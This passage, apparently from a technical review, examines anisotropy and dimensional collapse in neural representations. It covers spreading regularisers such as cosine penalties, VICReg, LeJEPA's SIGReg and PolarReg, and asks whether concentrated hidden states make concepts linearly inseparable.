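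A model can be isotropic at its output and concentrated in earlier layers. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) left out the last layer and found an average cosine of about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, but only about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They measured the last token of each passage, so these figures may not apply to other tokens.

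In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) divided hidden states into clusters and found that the states were nearly isotropic around the centre of each cluster. This would mean that much of the apparent cone comes from where the clusters lie. But subtracting each cluster's centre is enough to bring the average cosine close to 0, so a low average cosine within a cluster does not show that its states spread across many dimensions.

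The widest recent comparison is *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026), which covers 21 open base models from five families, run on sentences in ten languages. It reports average cosine and the number of directions needed to account for 98% of the variance. The table gives results for six of the models, with direction counts taken from the layer where the representations of different languages overlapped most.

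| Model | Average cosine | Directions for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

The hidden states of OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine and the same number of coordinates, 4,096, but OPT's variance is spread over thousands of directions, while nearly all of Qwen's lies in two. An average cosine of 0.99 means that the offset shared by all hidden states is about ten times as long as a typical deviation from it.

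Even the figure of two directions should be read with care, because a single coordinate that is very large for the first token of each text and ordinary for the rest could account for most of the variance. Removing the two strongest directions from Qwen3-8B's hidden states left them much more isotropic, and Holmström and colleagues found that what remained held most of the information about which language a sentence was in.

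Small differences in average cosine can matter when the values are near 1. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports 0.997 for the base version of Gemma-3 1B and 0.982 for the version trained to follow instructions. For vectors of length 1, the average squared distance between two of them is 2(1 − average cosine), or 0.006 for the base version and 0.036 for the instruction version. The instruction version's vectors are therefore six times as spread out by this measure. The paper also compares how models arrange emotions relative to one another. The base version's correlations with other models were only 0.17 to 0.25, while the instruction version's were mostly 0.53 to 0.63. The paper attributes the base version's low scores to the measurement, since cosines so close together leave little to compare.

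Some studies instead estimate intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the data lie. A curve that winds through a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it varies in three directions. Estimates based on the distances between neighbouring points usually rise over a network's early layers. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true value cannot rise, because a layer that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor can't turn a curve into a surface. The estimates still rose in all three of their language models, so a rising estimate is not reliable evidence that representations spread out from layer to layer. Effective rank, however, can rise, because a layer can bend a curve into new directions.

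Measures based on cosine ignore the length of hidden states, but this seems to matter little for finding concepts. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven language models. Probes did about as well on hidden states rescaled to length 1 as on the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than chance.

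How concentrated the hidden states are depends as much on the layer as on the model. At middle depth, the average cosine was above 0.85 in all 21 models that Holmström and colleagues studied, but in four of the five families it dropped sharply over the last two layers. In GPT-2, by contrast, it is highest at the end of the network. Results from GPT-2's output layer are therefore a poor guide to newer models, especially for edits in the middle layers.

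Fraser and Wielopolski's first claim is that training without a spreading term concentrates representations. If concentration means a high average cosine similarity, the claim fits the middle layers of most of these models, but not the reported figures for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. If it means using few dimensions, the claim fits Qwen3-8B but not OPT-6.7B, though both learned by predicting the next token.

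## What do spreading terms do, and what do they guarantee?

To stop representations from clustering, Fraser and Wielopolski add a penalty on similar pairs to the training loss. For a batch of B representations of length 1, the penalty is

1/(B(B − 1)) · Σ (zᵢ·zⱼ)¹⁰⁰,

where the sum runs over all pairs of different examples. Each dot product is a cosine, and the 100th power makes all but the largest cosines negligible. A pair 5 degrees apart costs about 0.68, a pair 10 degrees apart 0.22, and a pair 20 degrees apart only 0.002. Because the power is even, a cosine of −1 costs as much as a cosine of 1, so the term pushes a representation away from its exact opposite as hard as from a copy of itself.

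The force pushing two representations apart is the slope of their penalty. At an angle θ between them, this slope is 100 cos⁹⁹θ sin θ, which peaks at about 6 degrees and is zero at 0 degrees. If all the representations in a batch are identical, the penalty is therefore as high as possible but nothing pushes them in any direction, although a slight difference between examples is enough to start them moving apart.

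Unit length doesn't stop all representations from coinciding. In Fraser and Wielopolski's network, reconstruction helps the spreading term keep the colours apart, because the network is an autoencoder and can't rebuild different colours from one shared point. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, count reconstruction among the objectives that prevent collapse.

### What a pairwise penalty can miss

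With a power of 1, the penalty becomes the average cosine, and a power of 2 gives the average squared cosine. Wang and Isola's uniformity loss, from *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020), uses distances instead:

log [ average of exp(−2‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²) ].

The table compares the four penalties on large sets of unit vectors in four dimensions, the same number of dimensions as in one of Fraser and Wielopolski's networks. Lower values are better in every column.

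| Arrangement | Cosine | Cosine² | Cosine¹⁰⁰ | Uniformity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at one point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half at one point, half at its opposite | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Four perpendicular clusters | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.3 |
| Evenly around a circle | 0 | 0.5 | 0.08 | −1.6 |
| Evenly over half the sphere | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.002 | −2.0 |
| Evenly over the whole sphere | 0 | 0.25 | 0.002 | −2.4 |

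The average cosine can be 0 even when the vectors occupy only two opposite points. The average squared cosine is sensitive to missing dimensions, but it can reach its minimum of 1/4 with every vector in one of four tight clusters. Only the uniformity loss scores an even spread over the sphere better than every other arrangement.

Fraser and Wielopolski's term penalizes tight clusters strongly but missing dimensions only weakly. Spreading representations from a single point to a circle lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.08, so using the other two dimensions can reduce it only a little further. With few examples, the possible reduction is almost zero, because nine points spaced 20 degrees apart along half a circle already have an average penalty of 0.0005. The penalty is also the same for half the sphere as for the whole, because the term treats a vector and its opposite alike. Representations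 can therefore share a large offset without increasing the penalty.

### Pushing word embeddings apart

Gao and colleagues proposed penalizing the average cosine to fix the narrow cone. The average cosine depends only on the length of the summed unit vectors, so the penalty takes little compute. For a vocabulary of N words, a program only has to add up N vectors. For the same reason, any arrangement in which the unit vectors cancel minimizes the penalty.

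Gao and colleagues argue that the penalty evens out the spectrum because reducing the penalty lowers an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of cosines. The bound applies while the embeddings lie in a narrow cone, but no longer applies once they have spread out enough for some cosines to be negative. For example, if N embeddings are split equally between two opposite clusters, the matrix entries sum to 0, but the largest eigenvalue is N, the highest possible value.

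In the reported results, a recurrent language model's test perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, improved from 65.8 to 64.1. BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, rose from 27.30 to 28.38 for a base-size transformer translating English into German, and from 28.40 to 28.94 for a larger one.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, reran the language models with and without the penalty in the same software. With the penalty, perplexity on WikiText-2 fell only from 64.30 to 64.13, and without the final fine-tuning stage it rose from 65.39 to 65.54. They also found that switching to a newer version of PyTorch, a software library, lowered one baseline's perplexity on another dataset from 56.18 to 54.94. Gao and colleagues appear to have taken their baseline figures from the original paper,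 so a difference in software versions may explain part of their gain. Zhang and colleagues did not retest translation.

They also prove that the penalty does not always stop the drift. The unused token in the example could lower the loss forever by moving left, away from the hidden states (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, −1). The penalty depends on the direction of the token's embedding but not on its length, so it can turn the embedding but can't stop it from moving outwards. It is lowest when the embedding points directly away from the sum of the other unit vectors. Common words tend to point towards the hidden states, so this sum may point right, in which case the penalty also pushes the token left.

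A second theorem gives a broader condition for the drift. With a penalty weight of 1, the condition is that the model gives the token an average probability above about 4/N. Zhang and colleagues report that many rare words met it in their trained models. This is surprising, because 4/N is four times the probability each token would get if all were equally likely, and a well-calibrated model would give a rare word much less. The first theorem does not depend on this condition.

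Their own alternative, Laplacian regularisation, pulls words with similar contexts together. If all its weights are positive, as nearly all were in practice, its minimum is complete collapse. Training failed to converge when they made the term too strong. At moderate strength, it lowered perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, from 57.27 to 56.44, while the cosine penalty lowered it only to 57.18. A term can evidently improve a language model's predictions without directly rewarding spread, although on WikiText-2 Laplacian regularisation made the same model slightly worse.

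A method can also target the shape of the spectrum directly. In *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, Huang, Huang and colleagues restructure the output embedding table so that its singular values fall off slowly. They report that the modified transformers outperform the unmodified ones in language modelling and translation.

*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2022) applies repulsion to hidden states instead. Its contrastive term penalizes each pair of tokens in a text by max(0, ρ − 1 + cosine), so with a margin ρ of 0.5, it penalizes only pairs whose cosine is above 0.5. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with this term gave a perplexity of 23.82, compared with 24.32 for ordinary fine-tuning.

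Su and colleagues argue that anisotropy underlies repetitive text, but adding a spreading term alone hardly reduced the repetition. When the model always chose the most likely token, 67.36% of its two-token sequences were repeats, compared with 69.21% without the term. Repeats fell to 3.93% when the model also used a new rule for choosing tokens, which penalises a candidate whose hidden state resembles an earlier one. Under the same rule, the model without the term still had 44.20%. The rule depends on similarity between hidden states, and spreading them made that similarity a useful signal.

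### Penalties on variance and covariance

VICReg, a method for training image encoders on matching views, replaces pairwise repulsion with two penalties on the batch's covariance matrix C. If σⱼ is the standard deviation of coordinate j and there are d coordinates, the penalties are

(1/d) Σ max(0, 1 − σⱼ) and (1/d) Σ Cⱼₖ² over all j ≠ k.

The variance term keeps each coordinate varying, and the covariance term discourages coordinates from varying together. If two coordinates are copies of each other with variance 1, the variance penalty is zero, but their covariance is 1, so the covariance penalty is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

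Barlow Twins does something similar with the matrix R of correlations between the coordinates of one view and those of the other:

Σ (1 − Rⱼⱼ)² + λ Σ Rⱼₖ² over all j ≠ k.

The first sum makes matching coordinates agree across views, and the second makes different coordinates uncorrelated.

If VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are both zero, the covariance matrix has no zero eigenvalues, so the embeddings can't have lost a dimension. But training may not bring the penalties to zero, and the guarantee covers only the layer where they apply. The embeddings can also still be extremely clustered. The four points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have variance 1 in each coordinate and no covariance, so an encoder could divide a million photographs evenly among them and both penalties would be zero.

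Balestriero and LeCun give a subtler example, in which x follows a standard Gaussian and y equals x or −x with equal probability. Both coordinates are then standard Gaussians with zero covariance, yet every point lies on one of two lines that form an X. They prove that matching any finite number of moments (averages of powers, such as the mean and variance) isn't enough to determine a distribution. Matching more moments helps, but the gradients become unstable.

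### Matching a whole distribution

LeJEPA therefore tries to match the complete distribution. Its target is an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud centred at the origin with variance 1 in every direction. SIGReg, the term that enforces it, examines the cloud one direction at a time:

1. Draw a random direction a of length 1 and project the batch onto it, giving one number a·zₙ per example.
2. Compute the characteristic function φ(t) = (1/N) Σ exp(i t a·zₙ), which describes the shape of these numbers by their response to waves of different frequencies t.
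3. Compare it with exp(−t²/2), the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, by computing N ∫ |φ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt, where w gives less weight to high frequencies.
4. Average the result over many directions, and draw new ones at the next training step.

If every such projection is a standard Gaussian, the whole cloud must be an isotropic Gaussian. The direction matters because when the X is projected onto a 45-degree line, half of its points land exactly on 0, so that projection is far from Gaussian. Balestriero and LeCun also note that, in the limit of many directions, LeJEPA becomes VICReg if the test in step 3 checks only the mean and standard deviation.

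The argument for the Gaussian target is that a user may later train a probe on the frozen embeddings for a task nobody has specified. Under certain assumptions, the isotropic Gaussian minimises the worst-case error among embeddings with the same total variance. One supporting result is weaker than it looks, because it concerns how much a linear probe's weights vary between training sets. Without a penalty on the weights, rescaling the axes changes the weights but not the predictions.

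With SIGReg, LeJEPA needs no predictor, stop-gradient or slowly updated copy of the encoder. A linear classifier on its frozen features reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer. On a ten-category subset of ImageNet, about 50 networks from eight families all learned useful features, with accuracies of 91.5% to 95%. LeJEPA's training loss had a rank correlation of about 85% with accuracy, whereas SimSiam's loss predicted accuracy poorly.

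In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) report that SIGReg is much weaker on real batches than in theory. They adjusted batches of 256 embeddings to minimise SIGReg while restricting them to 48 of 64 dimensions. These batches scored closer to Gaussian than any genuine Gaussian sample. Even with only 32 dimensions, 90% of the batches passed the test at the usual 5% level.

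Sampling noise hides the missing dimensions in a batch of 256. If a cloud of points fills only 48 of 64 dimensions but keeps the same total variance, its variance along a random direction is still about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across directions. In a sample of 256 points from a true Gaussian, chance alone gives the measured variance a standard deviation of 0.09. Testing more directions doesn't separate the two cases, but a larger batch does. SIGReg rejected the 48-dimensional batches at 1,024 examples.

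A signal too weak to detect in one batch might still add up over thousands of them, so training results are stronger evidence. Das and Chaudhari measured LeJEPA's 64-dimensional embeddings on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and found a participation ratio of 22.6 at epoch 40 and 40.0 at epoch 200. They used 10,000 images, enough to make the downward bias from small samples minor. The embeddings had not collapsed, but they were far from isotropic.

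Comparing all pairs of embeddings makes the missing dimensions easier to detect. For random directions in 64 dimensions, the average squared cosine is 1/64, or 0.0156, and it varies by about 0.0001 in batches of 256. In a batch restricted to 48 dimensions, it is at least 0.0170, which is 11 standard deviations higher. PolarReg, Das and Chaudhari's replacement for SIGReg, therefore matches the whole distribution of pairwise cosines to the one expected from random directions, and separately matches the lengths of the embeddings to those of a Gaussian. With a simple version of PolarReg, the embeddings had a participation ratio of 49 to 53 from epoch 40 onwards.

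| Method, with a ViT-B encoder | Epochs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 100 | 72.1% |
| PolarReg | 100 | 75.5% |
| PolarReg | 400 | 76.7% |
| DINO | 400 | 78.2% |
| iBOT | 400 | 79.8% |

Better spreading improved accuracy within LeJEPA's family, but good features evidently do not require an explicit target distribution. DINO and iBOT prevent collapse by other means, including a slowly updated teacher network.

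### Raising entropy without a fixed target

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so a network could maximise it directly. The difficulty is that computing entropy requires the density of the embeddings, which nobody knows. Kappiyath, Sreelatha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization*, work with the score instead, the direction in which the density rises fastest. They add a little noise to each embedding and train a second network to predict the noise, which yields an estimate of the score. The encoder then minimises

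(distance between matching views) + γ · average of s(h̃)·h̃,

where h̃ is an embedding with noise added and s is the estimated score, which the encoder's update treats as fixed. The second part moves embeddings against the score, from crowded regions towards emptier ones.

A Gaussian cloud shows how this affects weak directions. If the embeddings have variance v along some direction and the noise has variance σ², the score at distance x from the centre is −x/(v + σ²). Moving against the score pushes the embedding outwards at a proportional rate of 1/(v + σ²). With σ² = 0.1, a direction with variance 0.01 expands ten times as fast as one with variance 1. A direction with no variance has x = 0 everywhere, so it receives no push on average.

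Entropy also rises if the network enlarges every embedding, so the method must limit scale, and the choice of limit determines which distribution is ideal. If the total variance is fixed and the mean is zero, the isotropic Gaussian, which is LeJEPA's target, has the highest entropy. If every embedding has the same fixed length, the uniform distribution on the sphere does. Kappiyath and colleagues reached 75.57% on ImageNet with ViT-L, a vision transformer larger than ViT-B, and report results comparable to VICReg and LeJEPA under the same conditions. The theory assumes an exact score, but the second network has to estimate the score of a distribution that changes as the encoder learns.

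Even a perfect isotropic Gaussian doesn't determine what each axis represents. Rotating the embeddings leaves their distribution unchanged, so a space with colour on one axis and shape on another fits the target no better than a space where each axis mixes the two. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, analyse a network that predicts how a scene changes after an action while keeping its representations' entropy high. At the optimum, the representation retains all the information about the scene that is relevant to these changes, but it may still mix the underlying factors. Their proof rules out mixing only when at least 2d + 1 actions change the scene's dynamics in sufficiently varied ways, where d is the number of factors.

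### What spreading costs

Pushing all inputs apart also separates inputs that belong together. Zhang and colleagues object to the cosine penalty because it treats synonyms like any other pair of words. Wang and Liu (2021), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, describe the same problem for images. InfoNCE pushes each negative away with a force proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is its cosine similarity and τ is the temperature. At τ = 0.5, a negative with a cosine of 0.9 is pushed about twice as hard as one with a cosine of 0.5. At τ = 0.1, it is pushed 55 times as hard. A low temperature spreads the embeddings more evenly, but it does so by concentrating the force on the most similar images, which may well show the same kind of object.

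Fraser and Wielopolski's term also acts almost entirely on close neighbours, but it stops pushing a pair once they are about 20 degrees apart. Reds can therefore still lie nearer to oranges than to greens, if the space has room for all of them.

An isotropic target can also conflict with matching views. In an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction, but Das and Chaudhari show that LeJEPA's matching loss works against this independence. If all views of image i have the same length ρᵢ, the loss is proportional to Σ ρᵢ²Dᵢ, where Dᵢ measures how much their directions disagree. For example, a clear photograph might have D = 0.1 and an ambiguous one D = 1. If one photograph's vectors must have length 1 and the other's length 2, the sum is 4 + 0.1 = 4.1 when the ambiguous photograph gets the longer vectors and 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 when the clear one does. Training therefore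 shortens the vectors of ambiguous images, which tend to lie between classes.

Enforcing the independence anyway, with a penalty for dependence, lowered the accuracy of the simple version of PolarReg on ImageNet-100 from 81.00% to 79.98%. SIGReg scored 78.92%. Das and Chaudhari point out that LeJEPA's published accuracy on ImageNet-100 varies by up to 7.7 points with the weight on the spreading term, although Balestriero and LeCun describe the method as stable across settings.

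For language models, more isotropy may not be the right goal. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2024) fine-tuned models with a term that could raise or lower isotropy. Lowering it improved performance in most of the models and tasks tested.

### A perfectly spread space that loses the response

Spreading terms act on the population of representations as a whole, so they need not protect any particular difference within it. Pang, He and colleagues (2026), in *PerturbJEPA*, construct an exact example from cell biology. A network represents cells before and after a drug treatment, and predicts the treated representation from the untreated one. Cells from different cell lines differ for reasons unrelated to the drug, which the paper calls their background. Let the untreated and treated representations be

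z⁰ = √(1 − s²) H + s R⁰ and z¹ = √(1 − s²) H + s R¹,

where H encodes the background, R⁰ and R¹ encode the two states, and s is a number between 0 and 1. All three vectors are standard Gaussians, and H is independent of the other two.

Each coordinate of z⁰ has variance (1 − s²) + s² = 1, and so does each coordinate of z¹. Both representations are therefore exactly isotropic Gaussians for every value of s. But the response to the drug is

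z¹ − z⁰ = s(R¹ − R⁰),

which shrinks in proportion to s. If R⁰ and R¹ are independent, a typical coordinate changes by 1.41 at s = 1, by 0.014 at s = 0.01, and not at all at s = 0. No term that looks only at the overall distribution of each state can detect the loss. The prediction loss makes matters worse, because a predictor that ignores the drug and copies the untreated representation has an error proportional to s. Reducing s to zero gives perfect predictions and a perfectly spread space in which the drug has no effect.

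The construction shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't show that training must reach it. In controlled training runs, though, Pang and colleagues saw the treated and untreated representations of the same background move closer together while the representations as a whole stayed dispersed.

Their remedy applies a spreading term to the differences themselves. For each pair of cell populations, a small network g turns the change in average gene expression, Δx, into an effect vector v = g(Δx). Training then makes the change in the average representation, Δz, match this vector after dividing by a constant α of 0.2. Matching alone would allow both vectors to shrink to zero, so Pang and colleagues also apply SIGReg to the effect vectors. If S is the spread of the effect vectors in a batch and ε is the mean squared matching error, the spread of the changes Δz is at least

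α(S − √ε).

With S = 1 and ε = 0.25, this gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the changes can't all be the same.

Pang and colleagues tested how well the network could identify which of more than 700 drug-dose combinations had produced an observed response. With matching alone, its top-ranked combination was correct 18.57% of the time. Adding SIGReg on the effect vectors, with the rest of the drug-ranking set-up unchanged, raised this to 87.47%. The full method reached 91.46%, compared with 88.06% for STATE, the strongest competing model.

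Even the bound on differences allows changes that vary from one cell line to another but are identical for every drug within a line. To prevent this, Pang and colleagues train the network to rank the correct drug and dose above the alternatives, which requires knowing which drug and dose each population of cells received.

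## Does concentration make concepts inseparable?

Fraser and Wielopolski's second claim is that crowded representations leave concepts inseparable. In *OrthoReg*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) similarly expect dimensional collapse to limit how well a linear classifier can tell representations apart. Only some kinds of concentration have this effect.

### Shifting and squeezing

Suppose a linear probe with weights w and offset b separates the examples with a concept from those without it. Now replace every representation z with z′ = Az + c, where c is a fixed shift and A is an invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix can undo its effect. Choose new weights and a new offset,

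w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and b′ = b − w′·c.

The new score of each example is then

w′·z′ + b′ = w·z + w′·c + b − w′·c = w·z + b.

Every example keeps its old score, so the new probe makes the same decisions as the old one. The argument also works in reverse, because A⁻¹ is invertible too. Shifting, rotating or stretching the representations therefore can't change whether they are linearly separable.

A linear probe can still separate a concept when a shared offset or a squeezed axis makes the embeddings nearly parallel. Suppose an example with the concept is at (1, 0.1) and one without it is at (1, −0.1). Their cosine similarity is about 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (1, 0), leaves (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), which point in opposite directions. A probe with w = (0, 1) and b = 0 separates them before and after the subtraction. Squeezing the second axis of the original points by a factor of 1,000 raises the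 cosine to 0.99999998, but a probe with w = (0, 1000) gives the same scores as before.

A high average cosine therefore doesn't show that a concept is inseparable, and neither does a low effective rank if every eigenvalue is above zero. In the linear networks that Zhang and colleagues analyse, weak directions shrink relative to strong ones throughout training, but the ratio of weak to strong doesn't reach zero in finite time.

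Dividing each representation by its own length is different, because the divisor varies between examples. It maps (1, 0) and (2, 0) to the same point, so it would erase a concept stored only in length. However, the probes that Aparin and Gaintseva trained performed almost as well after this rescaling.

### Merged points, missing dimensions and noise

Separability can disappear when A is not invertible. In the extreme case, a network gives two inputs the same representation, as a fully collapsed classifier does with two shades of red. Losing one dimension can also make a concept inseparable, even if all the points stay distinct. If three examples lie at (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and only the middle one has the concept, a horizontal line at height 0.5 separates it from the others. Without the second coordinate, the examples lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and no single threshold separates the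 middle one from the other two.

Exact merging is very unlikely in a language model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely get different hidden states at their last token. The squared distance between the two states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. At least one choice of weights separates the prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights have probability zero of landing in a set with no volume, and gradient descent does not move them into it.

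They also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. But a flat boundary may not exist even when all the points are distinct, as the three examples show. A distance of 0.001 is also useless if the noise is larger.

Suppose two equally common groups have averages a distance δ apart, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every direction around each average. The best flat boundary lies halfway between the averages and misclassifies a fraction H(δ/(2σ)) of examples, where H(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x.

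| Gap δ | Noise σ | Squared signal-to-noise ratio δ²/σ² | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 2.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 16 | 2.3% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.16 | 42% |

In the second row, the gap and the noise both shrink tenfold along with the rest of the cloud, so the probe is as accurate as before. In the third row, the gap shrinks tenfold but the noise stays the same. This cuts the squared ratio of gap to noise a hundredfold, and the probe does little better than guessing.

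Noise here means any variation unrelated to the concept, including variation due to other concepts. A network that learns to ignore a concept can therefore produce the third row without any overall concentration. In the drug-response construction of Pang and colleagues, for example, the response fades while the differences between cell lines keep the space perfectly spread.

When the noise differs between directions, the squared ratio becomes ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between the group averages and Σ is the covariance within each group. The map z′ = Az + c turns Δ into AΔ and Σ into AΣAᵀ, and the matrices cancel:

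(AΔ)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(AΔ) = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ.

So centring and whitening cannot lower the best achievable error of a linear probe. They can only make a good boundary easier or harder to find.

### Finding the boundary

A probe has to estimate its boundary from examples, and concentration can make this harder. A simple probe uses the difference between the two class averages as w and puts the boundary halfway between them. Suppose the true averages are 4 apart, and the noise has a variance of 1 along the line between them and in each of 990 other directions. With 30 examples per class, random errors in the estimated averages tilt w, and the probe misclassifies about 19% of new examples. If the 990 directions are replaced by 99 with a variance of 10 each, the total variance is the same but the error is about 38%. The best boundary would misclassify 2.3% in both cases.

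This agrees with a general theory by Sorscher and colleagues, which *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* applies to brain recordings. In that theory, learning from few examples gets easier as the class centres move apart, as the variation within a class spreads over more dimensions, and as less of that variation lies along the line between the centres.

A few dozen labels may still be enough to separate correct from incorrect answers in a language model. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests whether hidden states reveal that an answer is correct. Within a small subspace chosen using labels, comparing a state's distances to the averages for correct and incorrect answers did about as well as a trained linear probe in nine models. On Qwen2-7B, the two methods stayed within half a percentage point of each other with 10 to 100 labels. Features found without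 labels scored only 0.51 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Many probes are also trained with a penalty on the squared length of w. If an axis shrinks tenfold, the weight along it must be ten times as large to keep the same scores, and the penalty on that weight grows a hundredfold. The training loss may then be lower if w leaves the concept out. Gradient descent has a similar bias even without a penalty, because it changes w slowly along directions where the representations hardly vary.

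A probe can make a concept look less separable than it is when the features have badly matched scales, a problem image researchers often run into. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) reports that probes can give very bad results on such features. Subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation significantly improved the scores of encoders trained to reconstruct pixels, but hardly affected most others. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) found that a similar step had a strong effect for SimSiam and none for DINO. In *StableRep* (2023), such a step raised a probe's ImageNet accuracy from 71.4% to 73.5% for an encoder trained for 35 epochs, but did not raise it for one trained for 105.

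In *Lost in State Space*, a probe trained to predict from Mamba's final state whether a sentence was grammatical labelled all 1,043 test sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not. The paper attributes this to concentration, arguing that the states were so nearly parallel that the probe received an almost constant input. Two of its other results don't fit this explanation well. A probe on the same kind of state identified the sentiment of film reviews with 79.0% accuracy, which would not be possible with a constant input. A probe on Mamba's outputs at fixed points in the text also did better than chance on grammar, even though those outputs had a higher average cosine than the final states on one set of sentences (0.9999 against 0.9992).

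The probe in that study first applied LayerNorm, which rescales each example across its own coordinates and so leaves a shared offset largely in place. Standardising each coordinate across examples would help show whether the final state lacks information about grammar or the probe failed to detect it.

Numerical precision is a more basic limit. The algebra holds for exact numbers, but bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can represent only multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128. Coordinates of 99.9 and 100.1 therefore both round to 100, and subtracting the average afterwards can't recover the difference. Without the offset of 100, the deviations of −0.1 and 0.1 would have remained distinct.

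Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, raises a related concern. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* reports that some models with 4 million parameters predicted text well despite an extremely low effective rank in their output embeddings, but got much worse after quantisation. The pattern was less consistent in models with 75 million parameters. Nikolaou and colleagues found no merged prompts in three larger models after quantising the weights to 8 or 4 bits. This is limited evidence that concepts stay separable, because prompts can stay distinct even when a concept's gap becomes too small to distinguish from noise.

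### Crowded points and aligned directions

Whether we can edit one concept without disturbing another depends on the angle between their directions, which the average cosine between embeddings doesn't measure. For example, the four embeddings (10, 1, 1), (10, 1, −1), (10, −1, 1) and (10, −1, −1) all have pairwise cosines of at least 0.96. If the second coordinate records whether a text is polite and the third whether it is in French, subtracting one class average from the other cancels the shared 10 and gives the concept directions (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These are perpendicular, so removing politeness doesn't change the coordinate for French.

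The angle between two concept directions can be misleading when the hidden states vary much more along some axes than others. If the variances along two axes are 100 and 1, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Dividing each axis by its standard deviation turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares two directions in a language model using the cosine after such rescaling, called the whitened cosine, and finds that it falls from 0.47 at the first layer to about −0.2 in the last few.

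The whitened cosine measures whether two directions are more similar than expected from the overall shape of the cloud. The plain cosine measures how much an edit along one direction moves a state along the other, so it is the relevant measure for steering and projection removal. The whitened cosine is also harder to estimate. The 2026 paper computed each layer's covariance from 600 hidden states, which can vary in at most 599 directions. In all remaining directions, the result depends on a small constant added for stability.

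### Centring, removing directions and whitening

If anisotropy hides concepts, correcting it after training should help. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) tried this on word embeddings such as Word2Vec. The average embedding was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical one, and much of the remaining variance lay in about ten of 300 directions. They subtracted the average, then removed each embedding's components along the few directions with the most variance, about one for every hundred dimensions. The top two directions largely reflected word frequency.

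This brought cosines closer to people's ratings of word similarity by an average of 1.7 points over seven datasets, though one score for GloVe, another set of embeddings, fell from 77.0 to 74.4. Text classifiers improved in 34 of 40 tests. The similarity gains don't conflict with the algebra, since cosine changes when the origin moves. But deleting the strongest directions isn't invertible, so it can only remove information. The deletion helps when a task doesn't depend on word frequency.

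A large replication on modern sentence embeddings found smaller effects. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, removed each embedding's component along the average direction and rescaled it to length 1. Classification clearly improved in 29 of 38 models and clearly worsened in none, but they had favoured models with a large average embedding when choosing which to test. They also compared several treatments on five of the models, and the table gives the range of changes in average score over hundreds of tasks.

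| Treatment | Change in score, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the average only | −0.14 to +0.07 |
| Removing a random direction | −0.03 to 0.00 |
| Removing the average direction | −0.05 to +0.69 |
| Full whitening | −5.18 to −0.64 |

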